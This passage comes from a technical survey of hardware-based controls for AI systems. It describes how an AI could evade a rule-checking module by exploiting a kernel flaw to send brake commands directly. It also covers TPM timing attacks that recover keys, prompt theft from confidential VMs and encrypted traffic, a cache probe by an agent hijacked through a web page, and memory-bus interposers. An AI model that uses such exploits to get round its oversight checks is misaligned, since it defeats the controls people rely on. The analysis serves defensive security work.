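The third step assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove. Wang and colleagues reply that the quality of the rules is a question for governance, not technology, and that the rules need to cover only present and near-future risks because officials can update them. This is reasonable for an AI that makes mistakes, but much less convincing for the AI they describe, which would search for harm that the rules allow. Such an AI might drive legally onto a railway crossing and stop there, and an update would help only after the first accident. The module's logic keeps no memory between commands, so it would miss a dangerous sequence of individually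 acceptable steps unless the rule writers had included the relevant history in the state.

The proof also assumes that nobody attacks the hardware, so it doesn't cover a thief or a dishonest mechanic with access to the car. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chips used to verify AI agreements should aim to make tampering evident, because making it impossible is too high a standard. That approach works for periodic inspections but is less useful for a car, which could crash before anyone notices the tampering.

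The signatures have to hold too, and one of the suggested algorithms, Ed25519, is of a type that NSA's December advisory flagged.

### Why a verified start doesn't protect a running system

A more basic problem is that the proof leaves out the operating system. It has symbols for the module, the rules and the keys, but none for the Linux kernel that carries the module's output to the brakes. Wang and colleagues deal with the kernel separately, in a list of nine attack paths. They conclude that trusted computing blocks attacks on it, citing BitLocker and Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) as established examples. BitLocker relies on measurements from startup, and IMA checks files when programs open or run them, but neither shows that the code is free of exploitable bugs.

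Suppose the kernel has a flaw in the code that handles network messages:

1. At 8:00 the car starts. Every signature is valid, including the flawed kernel's, because the vendor signed the kernel without knowing about the flaw.
2. At 9:00 the AI sends a malformed message that triggers the flaw and gives it control of the kernel.
3. As with any exploit after startup, the PCRs don't change, and no signature check fails because the attack alters no files.
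4. The kernel enforces the rule that only the module can use the actuator port. The AI now controls the kernel, so it can send commands to the brakes directly.

Restarting the car would remove the attacker's code from memory but leave the flaw in place. The AI in this threat model can find every vulnerability, so the safety claim requires a kernel with no exploitable ones, and nobody has shown that Linux meets that standard.

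Wang and colleagues' best defence is that the part making the safety decision can be very small. The module accepts a limited range of inputs, and its rules allow no recursion or randomness. Engineers could test it exhaustively or prove its code correct, which nobody can do for a large neural network. This advantage covers only the module, not the software it depends on. The rule engines they suggest, such as Drools, are general-purpose programs, and Linux is far larger than any of them. Wang and colleagues list protecting the module's dependencies as future work.

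The reply would be much stronger if the module ran on a microcontroller with no general-purpose operating system and accepted only short, fixed-length messages. Engineers could then verify most of the code that the safety claim depends on.

Another approach is to collect evidence while the program runs. In *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) go beyond attestation with proof of execution, which shows that a particular function ran and produced a particular output. Earlier versions had to run the function without interruption, which could delay an urgent task such as braking. Their system, PEARTS, allows interruptions and uses TrustZone, Arm's TEE, to watch for other software that changes the function's data, timing or order of instructions. A prototype ran alongside an unmodified copy of FreeRTOS, a common operating system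 for small devices, with overhead they call modest.

PEARTS would expose some attacks that a startup measurement misses. However, the remote verifier gets the evidence after the function has run, when the actuator may already have moved. The proof also doesn't show whether the function itself was correct.

### Fitting the check into 10 milliseconds

A control loop that runs at 100 Hz has 10 milliseconds to read the sensors, choose a command, check it and deliver it. A person can't approve each command, because people need at least 100 milliseconds to begin a physical action, and the loop sends ten more commands in that time.

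The Infineon TPM that Sambrook and Sovio timed is too slow as well:

| Operation | Time | Share of a 10 ms cycle |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 signature in that TPM | 341 ms | 3,410% |
| Switch into TrustZone, Linux on a Raspberry Pi | 66 ms | 660% |
| Switch into TrustZone, simulated microcontroller | 2 ms | 20% |
| Sending one protected message on a vehicle's wires | 0.39 ms | 3.9% |
| Encrypting and checking that message in a dedicated circuit | 0.0013 ms | 0.013% |

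A TPM like this can still authorise infrequent actions. It could sign a request to enter self-driving mode, or release a temporary session key that the controller shares with the actuator. The controller then uses this key to give each command a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. Governable AI instead avoids the delay by using the TPM to check software at startup and leaving individual commands to the rule module.

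The session key sits in the controller's memory, unlike the TPM's own key, so an attacker who takes over the controller can copy it. Giving the key a short lifetime limits the damage, and so does a restriction that the actuator itself enforces, such as a top speed. A dedicated circuit could keep the key away from the processor, but it would still authenticate any command from the controller's software.

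### Authenticated commands in vehicles

Many devices in a car communicate over a shared set of wires called a CAN bus. Every device sees every message, and any device can send one under another's identifier. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) describes the car industry's usual remedy. The sender computes a MAC over the message's identifier, its content and a freshness value, such as a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ.

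AUTOSAR allows digital signatures but expects most systems to use MACs, which need much smaller keys and less computation. A P-256 signature would also fill all 64 bytes of data that a message can carry on CAN FD, the newer version of the bus. Classic CAN messages carry only 8 bytes, so two of AUTOSAR's standard profiles cut the MAC to 24 bits and a third cuts it to 28.

A random guess at a 24-bit MAC succeeds about once in 16.8 million tries. At 100 guesses a second, an attacker would need about 47 hours on average to get one forged command accepted. That risk might be tolerable for a throttle setting that the next message replaces 10 milliseconds later, but not for a command that fires an airbag. AUTOSAR notes that NIST considers 64 bits or more sufficient, and that anything shorter needs an expert's judgement.

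In *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness*, Krishnamoorthy and Nandha (2026) built a stronger version in a programmable chip. Each 64-byte message holds 46 bytes of encrypted content, a 16-byte tag and the last two bytes of a longer counter. The receiver works out the rest of the counter from the last value it accepted.

Suppose each message carries only the last two decimal digits of its number, and the receiver last accepted message 4,217. The next message carries 18, so the receiver tries 4,218, and the tag matches. If an attacker then resends message 4,205, which carries 05, the receiver tries 4,305, the next number ending in 05. The check fails because the tag was made for 4,205.

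The researchers tested this on a physical data bus, sending a torque command every 10 milliseconds. A separate device recorded ten commands for 75% torque during simulated highway driving and resent them while the simulated car was braking in a city. The receiver acted on all ten when unprotected, but with protection it rejected them and still accepted all 32,978 genuine commands. This is good evidence that the protection stops simple replay attacks, though the sender and receiver shared one chip, and the researchers tested altered messages only in simulation.

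The counter also has to keep its value when power is lost, or an attacker could restart the receiver and replay old commands. Writing every value to flash memory would wear it out, so the chip stores a limit about once every 1,024 messages and resumes from that limit after a restart. If only the receiver restarts, it may reject up to 1,536 genuine commands, which is about 15 seconds of driving at 100 commands a second. Storing the limit every 16 messages reduces the loss to 24 commands, or about a quarter of a second, but requires far more writes.

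The receiver checks the order of messages but not their age. An attacker who controls the bus could hold back a command and deliver it later, and the receiver would accept it if nothing newer had arrived first. A brake or steering system therefore needs its own time limit. With a shared key, any device that can check a message can also forge one. Giving each pair of devices its own key avoids this but creates more keys to manage.

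AUTOSAR's standard includes an optional override that lets a receiver accept messages that failed the check. An auditor should confirm that it is off in vehicles on the road.

### Running the check in a TEE

A message authentication code (MAC) shows that the controller sent a command, but not that the command was sensible. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) describes a system that also checks commands against a set of rules. The checks run in TrustZone, where a compromised operating system can't alter them. For a small line-following rover, the rules include a speed range and a requirement to steer right when the rover is left of the line.

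The rover's controller issues four commands every 200 milliseconds. Checking all four took the cycle to 261 milliseconds, and switching in and out of TrustZone accounted for nearly all of it. A flight controller, a robot arm and a syringe pump missed their deadlines too when the TEE checked everything. Hasan and Mohan's system, SCATE, instead checks a random selection, at most half the commands in each cycle in these tests, so that an attacker can't predict which ones will get through. All four machines then met their deadlines, but some attacks took longer to catch:

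| Machine | Cycle | Average extra delay in catching an attack | 99% of attacks caught within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 200 ms | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| Flight controller | 200 ms | 0.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Robot arm | 250 ms | 0.75 s | 3 s |
| Syringe pump | 300 ms | 0.6 s | 2.4 s |

Hasan and Mohan argue that physical inertia keeps a machine safe in the meantime. That seems fair for a slow rover, but a drone in free fall drops about 12 metres in 1.6 seconds, and a syringe pump can't withdraw a dose it has delivered. They also suggest sending several commands to the TEE together. This would need only one switch and looks like a better option for such machines. They assume, too, that the rules classify every command correctly.

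Protecting the check from tampering isn't enough if the operating system can stop it from running. With most TEEs, the ordinary operating system still decides when the protected code gets processor time. *RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a TEE that also guarantees availability. Chenyang Lu, one of the researchers, says in WashU's *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (2022) that its secure scheduler keeps safety-critical tasks on time even when the rest of the system is compromised. According to *Ringmaster* (2026), a flight controller would be an ideal use for a TEE, but few time-sensitive systems use one.

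### False sensor data

A correctly working controller can still approve a dangerous command if its inputs are wrong. In the steering example, the maximum angle depends on speed. If a false reading puts the car's speed at 20 km/h when it is actually 100, the rules will allow a turn that could roll the car over, even though the module, the rules and every signature are valid.

Feng and colleagues survey several ways to produce false sensor readings from outside a machine. Lasers can add false points to the data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with light, or hide a real obstacle from it. Sound at the right frequency can disturb a motion sensor, and a transmitter can imitate GPS satellites. A MAC on the sensor's messages doesn't help against any of these attacks, because the reading is already false when the sensor computes the MAC.

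Comparing different kinds of sensor is more useful. If the camera indicates a sudden change of speed but the motion sensor registers no acceleration, the controller can reject the suspect reading and switch to a safe fallback. This works only if enough sensors are still trustworthy. It works better if the controller does the comparison itself, since in this threat model the AI might falsify the readings.

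### Choosing a safe state

When a check fails, the right response depends on the machine. A syringe pump can usually stop pushing, but a drone can't simply switch off its motors, and a robot arm that releases a joint may drop its load. Sending no command can also be dangerous if the motor keeps following the last one. The actuator therefore needs its own timer. If it receives no valid command for, say, 50 milliseconds (five cycles at 100 Hz), it starts a fallback suited to the machine, such as slowing a car gradually.

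The timer also lets an attacker without a key stop the machine by flooding the bus until genuine commands can't get through. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha exclude such attacks from their design's scope. In two of their test runs, the standard receive buffer overflowed when a rejected replay of an earlier message arrived just before a genuine one, so they made the buffer four times larger. They also calculate that about 64 restarts of the sender, with no message accepted in between, would put its counter out of the receiver's range, and the prototype has no way to recover from that.

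Feng and colleagues recommend that safety-related stops keep working even if the main controller is compromised. For industrial robots, this means an emergency stop that doesn't depend only on ordinary software commands. Some stop systems now use software or wireless links, which an attacker can also target, so the operator has to protect the whole path from the button to the brake.

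## Leaks through timing, caches and traffic patterns

The earlier designs restrict access. A program may get a signature from a TPM but not the key, and a host may run a confidential VM but not read its memory. A secret can still leak while these restrictions hold, because a chip's response time, the parts of memory a program touches and the sizes of its messages can all depend on the secret, and an outsider can often measure them.

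### How signing time gave away TPM keys

The best-known TPM case involves ECDSA signatures. To sign a message with hash h using the private key d, the TPM picks a fresh random number k, computes a public value r from it, and then computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here n is a fixed public number, "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and k⁻¹ is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k. The signature consists of r and s. The TPM has to keep k secret, because anyone who learns it can rearrange the formula to get the key:

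d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

In a toy example with n = 101, k = 12, r = 45, h = 20 and s = 31, multiplying s by k gives 372, which leaves a remainder of 69 when divided by n. Subtracting h leaves 49. The inverse r⁻¹ is 9, because 45 × 9 = 405 leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 49 by 9 gives 441, which leaves a remainder of 37, the private key. A real n is 256 bits long, but the arithmetic is the same.

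An attacker with enough signatures needs to know only a little about each k, for example that it was unusually small. For any guess at the private key d, the attacker can calculate the k that each signature would have required. A wrong guess almost always makes some of these k values large. With n = 101, the attacker could try every key. For real keys, lattice reduction finds the d that makes every k small without trying every key.

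In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found two makes of TPM whose signing time revealed when k, the secret random number generated for each signature, was small. Intel's firmware TPM processed k in groups of four bits and skipped any leading groups of zeros. Each skipped group shortened signing by about one millisecond out of roughly 130. One k in 16 starts with four zero bits, and recovering the private key took 78 such signatures, so the attacker needed about 1,248 in total.

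| TPM | Attacker's position | Signatures needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics chip | Administrator of the machine | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator of the machine | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Ordinary user | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Client of a VPN server on the same local network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

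The last attacker had no account on the machine and only measured how long the server took to log in a client. Noise from a busier network would make these measurements harder to use.

Intel released a firmware update in November 2019, nine months after the researchers reported the flaw. STMicroelectronics produced a corrected chip, which the researchers tested and found resistant. The old chip had passed a security certification that explicitly covers timing leaks, so a certificate alone is weak evidence that a TPM has no such leaks.

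The usual remedy is constant-time code, which does the same work whatever the secret is. An operating system can also delay every answer until a fixed time has passed, but Moghimi and colleagues point out that it must know the longest the chip can take to answer. The delay hides the timing from ordinary users and network clients, but not from an administrator who can remove it.

### Later flaws in TPM code

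*TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) examined 78 TPM firmware versions from six manufacturers and found a worse flaw in some older Intel firmware, which always set the last 32 bits of k to the same value. An attacker needs no timing measurements and only nine signatures to compute the key, since nine signatures reveal 9 × 32 = 288 bits, slightly more than the key's 256.

Later Intel firmware fixed this, but an update doesn't protect a key that has already signed with the old firmware, so the owner has to replace the key too. Release signatures are public. If an agent's release key had signed nine packages on an affected machine, anyone could compute the key from the signatures on the company's download page.

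Svenda and colleagues also found new timing leaks in several Nuvoton TPMs. In three firmware versions, ordinary ECDSA signing took constant time, but key generation and two less common signature methods did not. *DROIDCCT* (2026) reports a similar flaw outside TPMs, on an Android device where an ECDSA signature took about two milliseconds less when the nonce k was at least eight bits shorter than full length.

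The newest flaw is in decryption rather than signing. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (August 2026) describes a timing leak in the reference code that many manufacturers build on. The leak undermines credential activation, in which a certificate authority uses an encrypted challenge to check that an attestation key is in a real TPM. A dishonest owner can submit a key made in software, receive the challenge, and send the TPM many altered versions of it. The time the TPM takes to reject each version reveals a little more of the secret inside the challenge. The authority then certifies the software key as if a TPM held it, and the owner can use that key to sign false PCR values.

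The attack requires privileged access to the TPM, but this requirement offers limited reassurance because attestation is supposed to work even when the machine's administrator is dishonest. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists AMD's and Intel's TPMs as affected. Of the 37 organisations in the list, 31 had the status "unknown" in mid-August, including the chip makers Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics.

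TPM firmware updates are slow to reach machines because both the TPM's maker and the computer's maker usually have to take part. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) therefore also suggests that the authority set a deadline for answers. The attack takes about one decryption per bit. If each decryption takes the TPM 100 milliseconds and the deadline is 100 seconds, the attacker can recover at most 1,000 of the 2,048 bits. The deadline doesn't affect an honest machine unless its TPM is busy.

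The group mainly advises replacing RSA endorsement keys with elliptic-curve ones. It published this advice before NSA's December advisory raised doubts about P-256, the only curve many older TPMs support. On those chips, the switch would replace a flaw that new firmware can fix with one it may not be able to fix. For now, updating the firmware, issuing new attestation certificates and enforcing a deadline looks better.

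### What a host can observe about a confidential VM

The host still schedules a confidential VM's processor time, supplies its memory and handles its disk and network traffic. A hostile host can use this control to watch the VM in three main ways.

A VM can leak information through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data in 64-byte blocks. The host and the VM share the cache, so the host can time its own memory accesses to learn which blocks the VM has just used.

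The host can also block the VM's access to chosen pages of memory. When the VM tries to use a blocked page, the processor pauses the VM and reports the page to the host. The host unblocks the page, lets the VM continue, and then blocks the page again. This gives the host a list of the pages the VM used, in order.

Finally, the host can interrupt the VM after every instruction, which is called single-stepping, and check the cache or the pages each time.

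These observations matter when a program's path depends on a secret. Some old RSA code performs a squaring for every bit of the private key, and also a multiplication if the bit is 1. If the multiplication code is on its own page, the host sees the key bits 1011 as four squarings, with a multiplication after the first, third and fourth. A simple constant-time version always multiplies, and discards the result when the bit is 0. For a key with equal numbers of zeros and ones, this raises the work by a third, from 1.5 operations per bit to 2.

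Intel has tried to stop single-stepping by having TDX let the VM run a random number of instructions after an interrupt, so that the host can't count them. *TDXploit* (2025) showed that a host could predict and influence that number, and so take one step every 3.7 milliseconds. At that rate, a million instructions would take about an hour, and a VM with a time limit on its own tasks would detect the delay. *Obelix* (2025) found no proposed countermeasure to single-stepping for AMD's SEV or Arm's equivalent technology.

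*TDXploit* also includes a cache attack that recovered an AES key from a TDX VM after 8,986 encryptions. The attack targeted an old AES implementation, based on lookup tables, that OpenSSL turns off by default. A key that decrypts model weights is therefore much safer if the VM uses a modern library with its default settings.

### Reading prompts from Intel TDX

Model servers have had less of this attention than cryptographic libraries. Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each one's number in a table. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts from a TDX VM by watching these lookups.

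The table groups its entries into short chains. In one example, "Hello" is in a chain that starts with "PAINT". The tokenizer reads the entry for "PAINT", then the entry for "Hello", where it finds a match and stops. The host can see which two memory locations the tokenizer reads, but not their contents. The vocabulary is public, however, so once the host has worked out where each entry is stored, it can tell that the user typed "Hello".

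Finding the entries took about six hours. The attacker sent the model roughly 4,000 prompts of its own and watched which pages the VM used, which made the model about ten times slower. After that, the attacker needed to see each user's prompt only once:

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the real prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
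| Profiles with full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The experiments used small VMs with one CPU core, so a busy production server might be harder to watch. But the attack doesn't need the model's weights. Moving the model to a GPU in confidential mode wouldn't help either, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU.

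The locations stay the same until the model server restarts. A daily restart would force the attacker to repeat the search, and a monitor inside the VM could check for the slowdown and the unusual number of page faults, but neither measure closes the leak.

A proper fix is a table whose lookups all access memory in the same pattern. Hornetz and colleagues tried one and found lookups 52 to 369 times slower, but each token still took only microseconds, far less time than the model needs. *OTRO* (2026) proposes another tokenizer of this kind.

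Fixing the tokenizer leaves other leaks in place. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator has already closed previously known prompt leaks, and attacks an optimisation inside the model. For any token, many of a model's neurons produce zero. Some servers save time by not reading the weights for those neurons, so which weights they read depends on the text.

The host watched only 100 neurons in the model's first layer and learned which were active for each token. It then ran its own copy of the model to list likely next tokens, and picked the first one that would have activated the same neurons. The reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap where 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the server by 3.7% to 7.2%, which an operator could easily miss.

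This attacker needs a copy of the base model's weights, which is realistic for a service built on a public model. The attack still worked when the service had added private fine-tuning that the attacker didn't have, although the host then had to watch 400 neurons. The attack would be much harder against a company's secret model. It targeted PowerInfer, a server running on the main processor. Servers that read every weight for every token don't have this leak, but they are somewhat slower. Jo and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which skipping weights cut one model's computation by 32%.

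### Extracting AMD's attestation secret

Software attacks can also compromise the attestation system. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on Milan, AMD's third generation of EPYC server processors and the first to support SEV-SNP. The attackers ran their own code in an old version of the firmware on the chip's security processor, which let them extract the secret seed used to derive the key that signs attestation reports. The attack exploits firmware rather than a side channel, but it also needs no hardware tools.

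Someone with the seed can compute the signing key for any firmware version and forge reports that show the latest one, so a broker's version check gives no protection. The researchers reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026. A broker guarding valuable weights could refuse all Milan chips until AMD shows that they can recover from the attack.

### Neighbours on the same hardware

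Some attackers are other customers on the same host and don't control it. *Spill The Beans* (2025) shows that an attacker sharing a processor's cache with a language model can recover 80% to 90% of a random API key, or about 40% of ordinary English text, after watching the model handle it once. The rates depend heavily on which tokens the attacker monitors. This gives operators another reason to keep API keys out of an agent's prompts.

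GPUs also have shared parts. NVIDIA can split one GPU into partitions for different customers, and its GH200 combines a GPU with a main processor and moves pages of memory between them automatically. *PAGE404* (2026) found that a customer in one partition could measure delays caused by another customer's page movements. From these delays, the first customer could tell with around 90% accuracy which program or language model the other was running, and could estimate the number of tokens a model had processed to within about five on average. The first customer could also learn about another that used only the main processor. NVIDIA has acknowledged the findings.

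*NVBleed* (2025) found a similar leak in the NVLink connections between GPUs. On Google's cloud, the leak crossed from one VM to another and could identify which 3D character a neighbour was rendering, scoring above 88% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Suggested remedies include restricting access to the GPU's performance counters and making its clock less precise. NVIDIA's confidential mode already locks the counters, but a program can still measure the delays with a clock.

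In both GPU results, an attacker learns what kind of work a neighbour is doing and how much, which is far less than the text of its prompts. Neither attack breaks confidential mode. A customer can avoid these leaks by renting whole machines, including all the GPUs on the same NVLink network, but may then pay for idle capacity. Renting whole machines does not protect against a hostile host.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

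A network observer needs no access to the server at all. Chat services usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. The encryption that protects web traffic hides the content of each message but not its size:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

If each message has a constant overhead of 100 bytes, messages of 103, 107 and 102 bytes contain 3, 7 and 2 bytes of text. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess whole sentences from such lists of lengths. Timing also gives clues. For example, some servers generate predictable words faster, and Carlini and Nasr showed that an observer can use this to learn something about the conversation.

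In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could recognise a topic from encrypted traffic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal and 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. For most of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure where guessing would score about 50% and a perfect classifier 100%.

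| Model tested in 2025 | Tokens per message (estimated) | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% |
| xAI Grok 2 | 1.0 | 99.0% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 98.6% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% |

These models are now old, and McDonald and Bar Or collected the data before any provider had fixed the problem. Sending several tokens together seems to help, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Qwen's replies were easier to recognise than GPT-4o mini's.

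For mass surveillance, McDonald and Bar Or project that if one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an observer could find at least 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models. The data can't fully support this, because with at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model, a classifier that raised no false alarms in the test could still have a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, about five of every six conversations it flagged would be unrelated to the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively, but they also note that real attackers could do better by collecting more data or watching one person over many conversations.

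They measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which resisted them more than most models did:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Send fake messages at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

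Random padding leaves the timing unchanged, and the random lengths tend to average out over hundreds of messages. But the improvement is larger than the scores suggest. Without padding, the version of GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's cloud scored 93.4% in the main test, but in the one-in-10,000 projection, an observer who flagged enough of its conversations to find a tenth of the targets would be right only 2.3% of the time. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques.

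OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied.

Padding every message to the same size and sending at a fixed rate would hide much more, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and delays the text. For an agent, it is often simpler to request the whole answer at once, since nobody is watching its text appear. The observer then sees only the total size and time, but even these reveal something. Zhang and colleagues found that total response time could indicate which language a model was translating into.

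### Shared prompt caches

Many AI services save the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share this prompt cache, one customer can send a guess and learn from the response time whether someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, and neither encryption nor attestation stops the attack.

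*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows that an attacker can guess a prompt one token at a time, because a match on the beginning already saves the server some work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt then takes at most a million guesses, compared with up to 10^50 for guessing the whole prompt at once. It takes far fewer if the attacker tries likely words first. The attacker's own guesses enter the cache and can push out the victim's prompt, so the attack needs careful timing and some repetition.

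The direct remedy is to give each customer a separate cache, but the service then has to process the same text again for each customer. It can reduce this extra computation by sharing only text that isn't secret, such as the standard instructions it puts before every conversation. Agents that a company runs on one account may still share a cache, so an agent that has read a malicious web page could probe for what another agent has been asked.

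### Which leaks the vendors promise to stop

Whether a side channel counts as a security flaw depends on what the vendor promised:

| Product | Position on timing and access patterns |
|---|---|
| Certified TPM chips | Inside the guarantee, since the certification requires resistance to timing attacks |
| Intel and AMD firmware TPMs | No such certification as of 2024, though Intel did fix the 2019 flaw |
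| Intel TDX | Outside the guarantee, though Intel has added defences against single-stepping |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Outside the guarantee, including a hypervisor that monitors page accesses and page faults |

The AMD entry follows Hornetz and colleagues' description. For GPUs, a customer should ask the provider for a written list of exclusions, because acknowledging a research finding is not a promise to fix the problem.

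*TDXRay* (2026), Intel's reply to the prompt-stealing attack, says that software inside the VM can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidelines. This is reasonable for a cryptographic library, which is small and maintained by specialists, but much harder for a model server, which has a lot of fast-changing code written for speed. *SparSEEty* shows that an optimisation can open a new leak even when the operator has fixed the tokenizer.

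Hardware changes could help more, but they depend on Intel. Hornetz and colleagues suggest letting a VM's owner turn off the host's ability to block pages, which many VMs don't need, though this would interfere with moving a running VM to another machine. They also suggest changing the cache so that the host can't detect the VM's data in it. That needs a new processor design, so it wouldn't protect servers already in use. Intel also announced a fix for the single-stepping weakness described in *TDXploit*, but it wouldn't by itself stop the prompt attack, which doesn't use single-stepping.

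## Physical attacks on memory and TPM chips

An attacker who can open a server can do more than a hostile host limited to software. They can tap the wires that carry a confidential VM's data between the processor and memory and, on many machines, the wires that carry output from a separate TPM. Tapping the memory wires used to require very expensive equipment, but since 2025 researchers have done it for less than the price of a laptop. They have also shown that an attacker can use a key taken from one server to deceive customers who think they are using a different one.

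### What server memory encryption leaves out

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt memory in a way that depends on three things:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

The encryption depends on the address, so the same data looks different in different places, but it doesn't depend on anything that changes with time. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. If a program writes 500 to an address, then 600, then 500 again, the first and third ciphertexts are identical. Someone watching the wires can't decrypt them but can see that the old value has come back.

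Intel's earlier SGX for consumer processors mixed a value that changed at every write into the encryption, and detected old data. *TEE.fail* explains that Intel dropped both protections in the server version to raise encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has since discontinued the consumer version, partly for performance reasons according to *TEE Anchor*.

The second protection dropped from servers is freshness, the assurance that memory holds the latest value written to it. Suppose a confidential VM keeps a list of agents that may request signatures. It removes agent 7 and writes the list back, but the write never reaches the memory module. The processor later reads the old list, which still includes agent 7 and decrypts correctly. A check value stored next to the list would catch a forged list but not this outdated one, because the old list still matches its old check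 value.

SEV-SNP stops a hypervisor from restoring old memory contents by restricting which software may write to each page, but those restrictions don't apply to a circuit attached to the memory bus.

### How repeated ciphertext reveals a key

Software that signs with elliptic curves often splits a secret number into small groups of bits and uses each group to choose an entry from a table. Suppose each group has two bits, so the table has four entries. The program computes each entry in one working slot in memory before storing it in the table, and later copies whichever entry it needs back into that slot. It fills the table in a fixed order, which an attacker can learn from the source code. By watching the slot during this step, the attacker can match each ciphertext to an entry:

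| Entry | Secret bits that choose it | Ciphertext in the working slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 7c |
| 1 | 01 | e1 |
| 2 | 10 | 3a |
| 3 | 11 | 95 |

The program then signs a message, and the attacker sees 3a, 95, e1 and 3a in the slot. These correspond to the bits 10 11 01 10, so the secret number is 182. If the encryption had included a value that changed at every write, none of the later ciphertexts would have matched the table.

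Constant-time code doesn't reliably prevent this leak. It may read all four table entries each time, which hides its choice from someone who sees only addresses, but it still has to store the chosen entry. In an ECDSA signature, the secret number is k, and an attacker who learns it can compute the private key from the signature.

On earlier AMD processors, an attacker could do this without touching the machine, because the hypervisor could read a VM's encrypted memory with ordinary software and look for repeats. AMD responded by making ciphertext hiding available on its Zen 5 server processors. This stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but the ciphertext still travels over the wires to the memory modules.

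### Four attacks in twelve months

An interposer is a small circuit that sits between the processor and a memory module. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one changes it.

The idea is older than the recent attacks. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, used the fact that addresses travel unencrypted to work out which parts of memory a protected program was using. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the price of such a setup at around $170,000, and that companies relying on TEEs often cited the cost as a reason not to worry. The newer attacks are much cheaper:

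| Attack | Published | Memory | Cost | Interposer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Active | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Passive | An Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Passive | An Intel key that can vouch for SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |
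| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Active | Forged TDX launch measurements |

Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can use one address to reach data that the processor protects under the other. Intel and AMD had already released fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack that also relied on duplicate addresses. Battering RAM gets past checks that look for duplicates only at startup, because the interposer can create them afterwards. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says that the attack leaves no trace and that the weakness is in the hardware, so software can't easily fix it.

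WireTap instead looks for repeated ciphertext. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers extracted the key that SGX servers use for attestation. This took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs. The researchers then used a forged attestation report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep contracts private. The network sent them the seed that protects its data.

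Both attacks used DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail showed that current servers were vulnerable too. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. It monitored only one memory channel, but the attacker in this scenario controls the operating system and could route the target data through that channel. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6.

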